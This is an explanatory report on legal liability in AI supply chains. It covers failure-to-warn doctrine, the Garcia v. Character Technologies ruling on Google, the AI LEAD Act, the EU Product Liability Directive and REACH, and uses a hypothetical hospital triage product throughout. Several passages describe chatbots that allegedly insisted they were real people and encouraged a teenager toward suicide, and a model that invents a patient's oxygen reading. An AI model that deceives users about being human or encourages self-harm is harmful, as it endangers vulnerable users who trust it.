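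Some courts are stricter with suppliers. *Rickicki v Borden Chem* (2018), in the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, involved two factory workers with silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. They had handled bags of silica before the bags carried any warnings. The court held that the employer's knowledge was evidence about whether the suppliers had done enough, but not a complete defence. Printing a warning on the bags would have been a minimal burden. Two judges dissented, reasoning that the employer was better placed to warn its own staff and had known exactly which kind of silica was dangerous.

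### A ski shop that had the right manual

Relying on a buyer to pass on warnings can succeed. In January 1981 Cathy Persons rented skis at Mammoth Mountain in California and wore her own thermoplastic boots. Without lubrication, these boots create too much friction for the Salomon 444 binding to release safely. Persons fell in deep powder, the binding did not release, and she injured her knee.

In *Persons v. Salomon North America, Inc* (1990), the distributor, Salomon, knew about the problem and had not told Persons. But there was evidence that it had told the rental shop, through technical manuals and certification courses that taught technicians to recognise and treat the affected boots. Justice Scotland upheld the jury's verdict for Salomon.

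Persons wanted a decal on the binding. Her own expert admitted that even he would have trouble picking out thermoplastic boots in a shop, and said that the proper check needed a measuring device. The instructions filled pages of the trial transcript and would not have fitted on a binding. The shop's technician, however, met every customer and could lubricate the boot on the spot. The shop also had its own legal duty to warn its rental customers.

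Salomon, unlike Special Electric, had told its customer about the exact fault that later caused the injury and what to do about it. A vaguer warning would probably not have been enough. Another binding maker, Look, had told skiers that well-adjusted equipment could minimise the risks of skiing but not eliminate them. In an unpublished ruling, the Ninth Circuit (1988), the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this did not meet Look's duty to warn of specific dangers, such as a binding that fails to release.

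### What a model maker would have to tell the triage firm

There is little guidance on applying any of this to AI. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers. But the test in *Webb* is fairly easy to apply to the triage firm, at least in theory.

Suppose the maker's tests show that its newest model underrates how urgently babies need care when the note mentions a fever only in the last line. The maker's terms already say that the model can make mistakes and that a qualified person should review its output in medical settings, but that warning is as general as Look's warning about skiing. A specific warning would name the model version, describe the kind of note that causes the error and how often it happened in tests, and suggest a remedy, such as putting age and temperature first in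 the note or leaving babies out of the ranking.

A warning needs to be as careful about the protection it recommends as about the danger it describes. *Gray v. Badger Mining Corp* (Justice Hanson, 2004), a Minnesota Supreme Court decision, concerned a foundry worker who developed silicosis. Badger Mining, which supplied the foundry's sand, had sent safety sheets that warned of silicosis and told users to wear officially approved respirators, which included disposable masks. But there was evidence that Badger knew these masks did not seal properly when the wearer moved about, and it had decided not to let its own employees use them.

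The foundry had given its workers yearly chest X-rays since the 1950s, and it monitored the air. But nothing showed that it knew what Badger knew about the disposable masks, so the court held that Badger could not win without a trial. The maker of an AI model used for triage would be in much the same position if it found in its own studies that busy staff usually accept whatever ranking the model suggests, but recommended that a nurse review the output without mentioning this.

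The case also shows why medical expertise is not enough to make the triage firm a sophisticated buyer. Its doctors know what meningitis looks like in a baby, and they probably know that language models invent things, much as Johns-Manville knew in general that asbestos was dangerous. But they can't tell from this that this version of the model loses track of a fever mentioned in the last line. Experience with an older version may not help either, since a replacement can fail in new ways, and a firm that has used one maker's models for years could easily overestimate its expertise.

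Doctors might even be the wrong people to find some faults. In a draft article on AI liability, Gringras writes that AI systems already give accurate medical information when physicians ask, which suggests that other people may get worse answers. If so, a model could do well when the firm's doctors tested it but worse on a nurse's hurried notes. A maker that knew this would have to warn its customer, because the customer's expertise would make the fault harder to notice.

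A specialiser can know enough to make a warning unnecessary. Hanson contrasted the Minnesota case with one in Wisconsin, *Haase v. Badger Mining*, which Badger won. Staff at the foundry in that case testified that they fully understood the dangers, kept up with new research and never relied on Badger's information when choosing safety equipment. A large medical software company with its own model-testing team might be able to give similar evidence, but a twelve-person firm with one hospital customer could not.

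The split between the California judges would matter most when a maker has published a fault but told no one directly. Suppose the problem with fevers appears on page 140 of the document that accompanies the model. Under the majority's rule, the maker could argue that any company selling triage software should have read that far. Under the Chief Justice's rule, the maker would have to send the firm a warning or know that the firm had seen one. The Chief Justice's point about cost is even stronger for AI than for asbestos, since the maker has an account for every customer that uses its hosted model and can email them all in a minute. But the maker would need to choose what to send, because forty alerts a week about every known quirk would make the one about fevers in babies easy to miss.

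The duty in *Webb* covers dangers that were "known or knowable" from the available science, so a maker cannot escape it simply by not testing, though outsiders may struggle to prove what tests would have found. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the threat of liability discourages leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and calls for regulators or neutral experts to check that they do. The sophisticated intermediary doctrine offsets some of this effect, because a maker that tells its customers about a fault has established part of a defence, but it does not reward the maker for finding the fault.

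### Relying on the firm, and reaching the nurse

Warning the firm is not enough if the maker had no good reason to think the firm would pass the warning on. Misranking a sick baby is an extremely serious error, so a court would probably expect the maker to do more than send an email. The maker could require the firm by contract to pass on safety warnings, and could ask to see the instructions that nurses receive. Records of these requests would also give the maker the proof of actual reliance that Special Electric lacked.

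The firm has reasons to pass the warning on, including its own liability, but telling a hospital that the product is unreliable for infants could hurt sales. If the maker learns that the firm is advertising the product for children's wards without any caution, it can no longer reasonably rely on the firm to pass the warning on. A maker that hosts the model may have evidence of this in its logs, but it is less clear whether it has to look. The court judged a supplier by what a reasonable company would have known about its buyer, and it remains unsettled how much of its customers' traffic a reasonable AI company would read.

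Hosting also weakens the supplier's excuse that it could not reach users. The Chief Justice suggested in 2016 that information technology might let even sellers of raw materials identify people at risk and warn them. A hosted model produces every answer the nurse sees, so the maker could train it to add a caution whenever it ranks a baby. Unlike a skier looking at a decal, the nurse could act on the caution immediately by examining the baby.

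But the answer goes to the firm's software before it reaches the nurse, and if the software displays only a place in the queue, the nurse never sees the caution. The maker cannot redesign the screen, and even a visible caution will soon go unread if nurses see it forty times a shift. It makes sense for the firm to write the warning that nurses see and for the maker to check that there is one. The patient is the person in danger but can do nothing with a warning about a language model, and depends on the nurse much as Persons depended on the technician. But not every court would accept the defence in a patient's case. Nelson (2004), in *Tort Law—Shades of Gray*, recommended limiting it to employment, where the person at risk works for the buyer.

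Even a perfect warning would not protect a supplier from every claim, because the doctrine applies only to failures to warn. Special Electric could not have made crocidolite safe, but a patient could argue that a maker hosting its model should have corrected or withdrawn it instead of sending emails about the fault.

When companies download a model's weights, the maker's position is closer to that of the mine that shipped the asbestos. The maker can attach a warning to the files, as a supplier can label a bag, but it may never learn who downloaded them or why. This makes it impracticable to warn nurses directly, which helps the maker, but it also makes reliance hard to prove, because the maker would have to show that it reasonably trusted a company it had never heard of.

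## Character.AI and Google: a language model as a component

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida applied the component parts doctrine, which had protected DuPont in the Teflon lawsuits, to a language model. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies (usually called Character.AI, like its app), its two founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the app, which lets people converse with fictional characters, celebrities and supposed therapists. Ramakrishnan describes the case as the first major tort suit over chatbots of this kind.

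Unlike an ordinary specialiser, which buys access to someone else's model, Character.AI had its own. Much of Garcia's case against Google depended on where that model came from.

### What Garcia alleged about Google

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized Garcia's allegations about Google's role. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were engineers at Google, where they developed a conversational language model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" that such models produce. Google still encouraged the two to stay and keep developing the technology.

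The founders started work on their own company while Google still employed them, left in November 2021, and launched Character.AI almost a year later. Garcia alleged that they had invented and first built the app's model at Google. She made this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but can't yet prove.

In May 2023 Google began a partnership to supply Character.AI with cloud computing, including the specialised chips that ran the model. In return Google received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. In August 2024, five months after Sewell's death, the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed Character.AI's model and rehired the founders. Garcia alleged that the deal left Character.AI "a shell of a company".

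Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". According to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*, Google said it had only a licensing agreement and no ownership stake. In court, Google argued that an investor and service provider was not a manufacturer.

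### Why the judge let the claim proceed

The judge used section 5 of the *Restatement*, under which a component's supplier can be liable if the component is defective or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product.

For Google to be liable, it first had to have supplied a component. Google had published some of the technology behind LaMDA, but the judge held that it would not be liable merely because Character.AI had used similar technology. She compared this with an earlier case in which a generic drug maker had copied a brand-name company's label. The copying did not make the brand-name company a supplier of a component of the generic drug. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development, and the judge accepted this as enough.

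The judge relied on the cloud partnership when assessing substantial participation. Garcia had alleged that Google's chips were necessary to build and maintain the app, and that it "wouldn't be a product" without them. The judge contrasted this with a case in which another court had found no substantial participation by a company that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's humanlike manner once it was part of the app. The characters stuttered to show nervousness, appeared to be typing, and often insisted that they were real people.

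The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. This claim requires actual knowledge and substantial help. To show knowledge, Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers. On substantial help, the judge distinguished a Supreme Court case about terrorists who had used Twitter like any other member of the public, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs.

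The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which meant assuming that Garcia's factual allegations were true and deciding whether they would support a plausible claim. The order therefore let Garcia try to prove Google's involvement, but it did not decide whether Google had built any of the model, whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Other courts do not have to follow the order, because it came from a single trial judge. DuPont's victory in the Teflon litigation carries more weight, because the judges there had evidence before them and an appeals court reviewed the result.

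Two other parts of the order were also provisional. The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge was also "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

### Could every model maker be liable?

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the order was extremely dangerous for the AI industry. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he disclaimed expertise in product liability but suggested that the reasoning could make any company strictly liable if it let others build on its model and one of their products caused harm. Model makers might then offer only their own products, leaving an already concentrated industry with even fewer competitors. Suppliers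 of implant materials threatened a similar withdrawal in the 1990s, and some carried it out.

The substantial participation requirement should prevent the worst of this, since a standard service sold to every customer probably does not meet it. The alleged facts about Google were also unusual for a model maker: its engineers had built the model and left with the idea, and Google then financed their company and supplied it with tailored computing.

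Still, the judge's reasoning about the chips gives Goldman's worry some support. Vitek could not have made its implant without Teflon either, but that did not make DuPont a participant in the design. Every maker that hosts a model also supplies the computing power to run it, so if supplying necessary computing power counted as participating in the design, almost all of them would be participants. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, took a similarly broad view, telling Law360 it was "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying the app's "digital infrastructure".

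The dates in the order make the chips seem even weaker evidence. The app had been public for months before the May 2023 partnership, and Sewell had downloaded it on 14 April. Google's computing may have kept the app running and helped it grow, but a partnership that began later seems unlikely to have shaped the original design. The founders' earlier work at Google was more relevant to the design, though Garcia would have needed evidence that the app used Google's technology and not only the engineers' experience.

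Goldman also pointed out that the judge could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done to fix the problems after 2021. If either company had reasonably believed the fixes worked, the case that Google knew it was helping to distribute a defective product would be much weaker.

A maker can be liable without any participation if the model itself is defective, and this was already true before *Garcia*. A humanlike manner is a poor example of such a defect, because a company selling language practice or interactive fiction may want it. The complaint makes more sense as an objection to putting a humanlike model into an app for children. Character.AI had rated its app as suitable from age twelve.

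### The settlement and the bankruptcy

In January 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The order still stands, but no jury heard the evidence, so it is unknown whether Google would have lost.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company had struggled with revenue as well as lawsuits, Harrison Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Court filings put its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026).

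Character.AI announced the results of an auction on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs, a newly formed company, bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the models. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims that Character.AI holds. The sales still need a judge's approval. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the sales are expected to be completed at the end of the month. Together, the bids are worth about 2% of the 2024 deal with Google.

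Character.AI still faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to self-harm and suicide, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A US bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company that files. Injured people then usually share whatever is left with its other unsecured creditors after lenders that hold collateral are paid. A buyer in a court-approved sale can usually take the business free of most old claims, so the app may continue under an owner that owes earlier victims nothing.

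If the invented triage firm has €300,000 and owes a patient €2 million, the patient can recover at most 15% of the loss from it, and less if the firm has other debts. The pause does not normally protect a solvent co-defendant, so a claim against the model maker may be the only one worth pursuing. The patient would still have to show that the maker was legally responsible.

Bankruptcy can also disrupt efforts to monitor a product and investigate what went wrong. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block the sale because of the users' private chats. By their count, 2.1 million accounts belonged to minors. Character.AI has since said that it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer. This protects the children's privacy, but some of those chats may be the best evidence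 in a child's lawsuit, so someone will need to preserve them.

### Suits in which one company made the model and the app

Many of the more recent cases do not raise the question of how to divide responsibility. Ramakrishnan lists nine lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT and one against xAI, and in each the company being sued had both trained the model and run the chatbot. Similarly, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Google lost its attempt in July 2026 to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by Google's own AI. These cases may establish what counts as a defective or carelessly tested model, which would help people who later sue a maker over someone else's product, but they won't establish how much of the blame belongs to the company that adapted the model.

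### Negligence with a malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan would make negligence the main basis for liability. Product liability applies only to products that someone has sold or commercially distributed, so it may not cover a model that its maker gives away without a commercial motive. Courts could extend it to that maker, but everyone in the chain of distribution is generally liable for a defect, so a hobbyist who downloaded the model and put it in a free app could then be liable too. Under negligence, a court would consider what the maker and the hobbyist should each reasonably have done.

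Negligence also covers mistakes that have little to do with the model's design. For example, a maker might supply a sound but dangerous model to a company that plainly lacks the competence to use it safely, or fail to notice that a customer was fine-tuning a model for a harmful purpose. Under standard jury instructions on defective design, jurors compare the product with a safer alternative, which is an awkward way to judge whether a maker did enough testing or had enough staff checking for misuse.

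The drawback is that an injured person has to prove carelessness, usually by obtaining the company's internal records. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule to make this easier. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, a jury could infer that the developer had been careless without other evidence. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it took reasonable care.

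This works best when one company controls the whole product. If the triage product ranks a child with meningitis below a patient with a sprained ankle, it has clearly malfunctioned, but the cause might be the base model, the firm's fine-tuning or an outdated protocol. The stronger version could help if courts applied it to both companies, since each would have a reason to produce its test records, but it would also expose a careful model maker to a trial over its customer's mistake.

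### Making liability follow control over fine-tuning

Liability could also depend on who controlled the changes to the model. A specialiser that retrains downloaded weights controls the whole process, so it would be liable for the effects of the retraining. When fine-tuning goes through the maker's interface, the two companies share control, and it seems reasonable to hold the maker liable for the checks it performs.

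The rule would encourage whoever changes a model to test it again afterwards. But a court would have to separate the effects of fine-tuning from faults already in the base model. Running the same cases through the model before and after fine-tuning would help. The maker may have withdrawn the original model by the time anyone sues, so a specialiser would be wise to keep the results of such a test. The rule does nothing about insolvency, and could leave more of the liability with small companies that cannot pay.

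### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products, so plaintiffs would no longer have to argue, as Garcia did, that they are. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, which resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

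The bill's "deployers" include anyone who operates an AI system for themselves or for someone else, so both the triage firm and the hospital are deployers. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it made a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change to the product's purpose, function or design that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

A maker that sells a fine-tuning service has authorised its customers to fine-tune, so a firm that used the service as intended would probably not have made a substantial modification. The firm might still count as the developer of its own triage software, because the bill's definition includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system. If a maker tried to protect itself by declaring that its model was not for medical use, but knew that dozens of customers were building medical products with it, it could hardly claim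 not to have anticipated them. DuPont, which knew about Vitek's implants from the start, would have had the same difficulty. The bill would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers.

Under the bill, a deployer can be held liable in place of a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and may then try to recover the money from the developer. So if the triage firm counted as a developer and went bankrupt, the hospital might have to pay. The bill has no corresponding rule that would make a solvent model maker pay for a bankrupt specialiser's mistakes. If both companies contributed to the harm, the bill appears to make each liable only for the portion its own conduct caused. Someone in Garcia's position would still have to prove a case against Google itself.

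PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, still listed the bill as "Introduced" in August 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Since it was introduced, members of Congress have proposed other bills. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would remove some of the obstacles third parties face in suing AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

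## The EU's product liability law from December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lists software among the products whose manufacturers are strictly liable for defects. Claimants under it will not have to argue that software is a product, as Garcia had to do for a chatbot app in an American court. The directive applies to products first marketed after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, and a correction in May 2026 changed the date. The directive replaces one from 1985, which still governs products that were on the market earlier.

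The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, states in its recitals (the numbered explanations before the articles) that software is a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The recitals don't mention general-purpose models by name. But a component can be any item, tangible or not, that a manufacturer builds into a product or connects to it, including a digital service the product needs to work. That seems broad enough to cover a hosted model.

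### What a patient has to prove

An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, what its intended users need, and how other products connected to it may affect it. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital could not use it to recover its own losses.

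Warnings help a supplier less than they did in *Webb*, where telling an informed buyer about a danger could have defeated the claim. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Contract terms can't limit a patient's claim under the directive either, so a disclaimer like the one DuPont had Homsy sign would have no effect.

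### When both companies are liable

The triage firm is the manufacturer of the finished product, since it develops the product and sells it under its own name. It is liable for any defect in the product, including one that comes from a component it built in. The component's manufacturer is liable alongside it if:

- the component is itself defective
- the finished product's manufacturer integrated the component, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so
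- the component made the finished product defective.

Their liability is joint and several, so the patient can demand the whole sum from either company. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under each country's own rules. A third party's mistake does not reduce what the patient can claim, so neither company could pay less on the grounds that a nurse should have noticed the bad ranking.

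A component maker can avoid liability by proving that the finished product's defect resulted from that product's design, or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. Similar reasoning protected DuPont in the United States, and DuPont might well have won under this rule too. But the burden of proof is on the component maker, so it remains liable if the evidence is unclear.

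If the hospital instead connected a model of its own choosing to the firm's software, the firm would be liable only for that software. The firm does not consent to the connection merely by making it technically possible or recommending certain brands. Its software could still be defective if it failed to allow for errors that such models foreseeably make. If the model were defective, the patient could still claim from its maker. A hospital that built a triage tool for itself would be the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

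An American model maker is liable on the same terms as a European one, and the patient can also claim compensation from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

### Fine-tuning and updates

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety law decides what counts as substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the EU AI Act sets the relevant threshold for AI, so a company that becomes a new provider under that Act would also become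 a new manufacturer.

This rule matters less to the triage firm than it seems, because the firm is already the manufacturer of its own product. It matters more to the model maker, which wants to show that a fault came from somebody else's later changes. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes one it authorised or consented to. A model maker that sells a fine-tuning service has plainly authorised its customers to fine-tune.

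The law is much less clear about downloaded weights. Read literally, a licence that lets anyone modify a model looks like consent to every modification. It's hard to believe the legislators wanted a company to be liable for whatever strangers do to its model, and courts may well interpret consent more narrowly, but the text doesn't settle the question.

The modifier has its own defence if it can prove that the defect is in a part of the product its changes did not affect. This defence works well for a refurbished washing machine with a faulty original motor. But fine-tuning can affect a model's behaviour on almost any task, so the firm would struggle to identify an unaffected part unless it had tested the original model and found the same mistake.

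Updates also extend the maker's liability. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, and during that time it is liable for defects that come from its software, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the maker of a hosted model changes it in March and the model starts to overlook fevers, the maker can't defend itself by showing that the model was sound in January. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, and releasing a better version does not prove that the old one was defective.

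A manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. As with the "known or knowable" dangers in *Webb*, the company's own ignorance is no excuse. Courts judge this defence by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. If the product remains under the manufacturer's control after release, courts also consider whether the defect could have been discovered during that period. If researchers published the flaw in 2028, a maker still hosting the model would find it hard to use this defence for later injuries.

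### Evidence from inside the companies

Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents for this purpose, and the court can restrict who sees trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

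The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. If the claimant has established a defect and the injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

The presumption most likely to matter for AI applies when a case is excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. A patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

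These rules favor patients far more than the American law of 1998, which shielded most of an implant supplier's files from disclosure. But the directive sets no rules for getting evidence from companies outside the lawsuit. If the patient sues only the triage firm, the firm can't hand over the maker's test results unless it has them. A presumption that the triage product is defective also doesn't obviously establish that the base model is. The patient would do better to sue both companies, and quickly, because a maker that deletes its logs after 30 days may have little left to disclose.

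### Free models and small suppliers

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university released a model in this way and the triage firm built it into a product, the patient could claim from the firm but not from the university. The firm would have nobody to share the cost with under the directive.

A company that gives away its weights can't assume this exclusion covers it. Supplying free software can still be commercial, for instance if the supplier collects personal data in return and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. The recitals also describe open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, copy, study, change and redistribute the software, so a model licence that bans certain uses might not qualify. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian practitioner's article on the new rules,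 Januschewsky (2026) doubts that a free tool on a company's website would be excluded, because the business context probably matters more than the price.

A manufacturer that builds a small supplier's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover its losses from the supplier if the software proves defective. The supplier must have been a micro or small enterprise, counting any partner or linked companies, when it put the software on the market. The patient can still sue the supplier directly.

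The clause fits a small supplier that sells to a large manufacturer, but in AI the supplier is usually the large company. It would help the twelve-person triage firm only if, for example, a big hospital-software company built the firm's triage module into its own product. It does not stop a large model maker from asking the firm to give up its own right of recovery. National law determines whether such a term is valid.

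### Two errors in the triage product

Suppose a patient with pneumonia arrives and the nurse does not record an oxygen level. The base model generates a false healthy reading of 98%, the product ranks the patient near the bottom of the queue, and a court later sets damages at €2 million. As before, the firm has €300,000. Tests show that the model generates the same reading without the firm's fine-tuning or instructions.

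The firm is liable for the full €2 million as manufacturer of the finished product. The maker is also liable if the base model is defective, but it would probably strongly dispute that the model is. It could argue that everyone knows language models invent things, and that the defect was the firm's failure to design a check of every number in the output against the nurse's note. A court might accept that, though the argument seems weaker for an invented measurement than for a debatable ranking.

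If the maker loses, the patient can collect the whole €2 million from it. Suppose national law puts 80% of the loss on the maker and 20% on the firm. The maker can claim €400,000 from the firm, but the firm has only €300,000, so the maker ends up paying €1.7 million. The result is the same if the patient first takes the firm's €300,000 and then collects the rest from the maker. If the firm were rich enough to pay the patient the full amount, it could then recover €1.6 million from the maker. Under the US AI LEAD Act, which appears to make each company pay only for its own share, the patient would get €1.9 million and lose the other €100,000.

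In another case, the firm has fine-tuned the model only on adults' notes. A newborn arrives with a heart rate of 70, which is normal for an adult but dangerously slow for a baby. The product treats the case as routine, while the original model ranks the same note correctly. Damages are again €2 million.

Here the firm is liable and the maker probably isn't. If the firm retrained downloaded weights, the maker can show that the model it supplied handled the case properly. If the firm instead used the maker's fine-tuning service, the baby's family could argue that the tuned model is itself a defective component, that the maker produced and hosts it, and that the maker authorised the change. The maker's best reply would be that the firm's training examples were instructions from the finished product's manufacturer. This defence seems to have been written for made-to-order parts, so using it here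 would be new, but it fits the facts fairly well.

If the reply succeeds, the family can collect only the firm's €300,000. The firm can't recover anything from the maker, because the directive allows recourse only between companies liable for the same damage. Joint liability protects patients from a specialiser's bankruptcy only when the maker is also liable. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but doesn't require them to. The family could also sue the hospital for negligence under national law.

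### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Each of the 27 member states must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months to go, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, making it at least the fourth to finish. Other states may also have finished during the autumn, as the Dutch and Slovak bills were already in parliament. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

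In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on an EU directive directly against a private company. The patient would have to use the existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

The national laws also differ. The directive lets countries exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Reed Smith reports that Finland, which has long excluded it, will continue to do so. The Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption, and it is doubtful whether the directive allows that.

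The European Commission had proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have eased the burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts. It formally withdrew the proposal in October.

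Some members of the European Parliament want it back. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in an October debate, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. That answer seems incomplete because, as Hacker and Holweg point out, the AI Act does not cover liability. They expect national courts to consult its requirements when deciding how careful a company should have been. But the newborn's family, suing the hospital because the firm has run out of money, would still have to prove the hospital's carelessness under their own country's rules of evidence.

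## REACH: how chemical makers and users share safety work

Liability law leaves a company to guess which tests a court will expect, whereas EU chemicals law assigns the safety work in advance. The main law is *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). It deals with a split in knowledge much like the one in an AI supply chain. The maker of a solvent knows its chemistry but can't visit every workshop that buys it, while a workshop's owner knows the room size and shift lengths but not the toxicology.

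REACH connects chemical makers and users through the exposure scenario, a written description of the conditions under which people can use a substance safely. The maker writes it, and the user compares its own workplace with those conditions. If they don't match, the user has to address the difference.

### From registration to the data sheet

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before putting it on the market. The registration includes data on the substance's properties, and the law requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

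At 10 tonnes or more a year, the company must also write a chemical safety report. The company first works out what harm the substance can do and at what dose. If the substance is hazardous, the company then estimates how much people and the environment will be exposed to in each "identified use", meaning each use it is willing to support. If an estimate is too high, the company can assume better ventilation or shorter shifts and calculate again. The conditions that give an acceptable result become the exposure scenario for that use.

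Suppliers attach the scenarios as an annex to the safety data sheet, a standard document on a chemical's hazards, handling and disposal that they give to business customers. In its guidance for users, ECHA calls the two together an extended safety data sheet. A paint company that buys the solvent must include the relevant conditions in the sheet for its paint, and the distributor that buys the paint must pass that sheet on. When a supplier learns something new about the hazards or the necessary protection, it must update the sheet without delay and send it to everyone it supplied in the previous 12 months.

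### A workshop without an extractor

Suppose a furniture workshop uses three tonnes of a solvent a year to glue chair frames. In rat studies, the solvent did no harm at 500 mg per cubic metre of air. The solvent's maker divides this by a safety factor of 10, since people may be more sensitive than rats and some people more sensitive than others, and sets the safe limit at 50 mg.

Gluing in an unventilated room would put 200 mg of vapour into each cubic metre of air, which is above the safe limit of 50 mg. The maker's scenario therefore assumes an extractor that removes 90% of the vapour, leaving 20 mg. Dividing this exposure by the safe limit gives 0.4, and a ratio below 1 means that the risk is under control.

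The workshop has no extractor. Its exposure is 200 and its ratio is 200/50, or 4, so the scenario does not cover the workshop, even though the data sheet names gluing furniture as the use.

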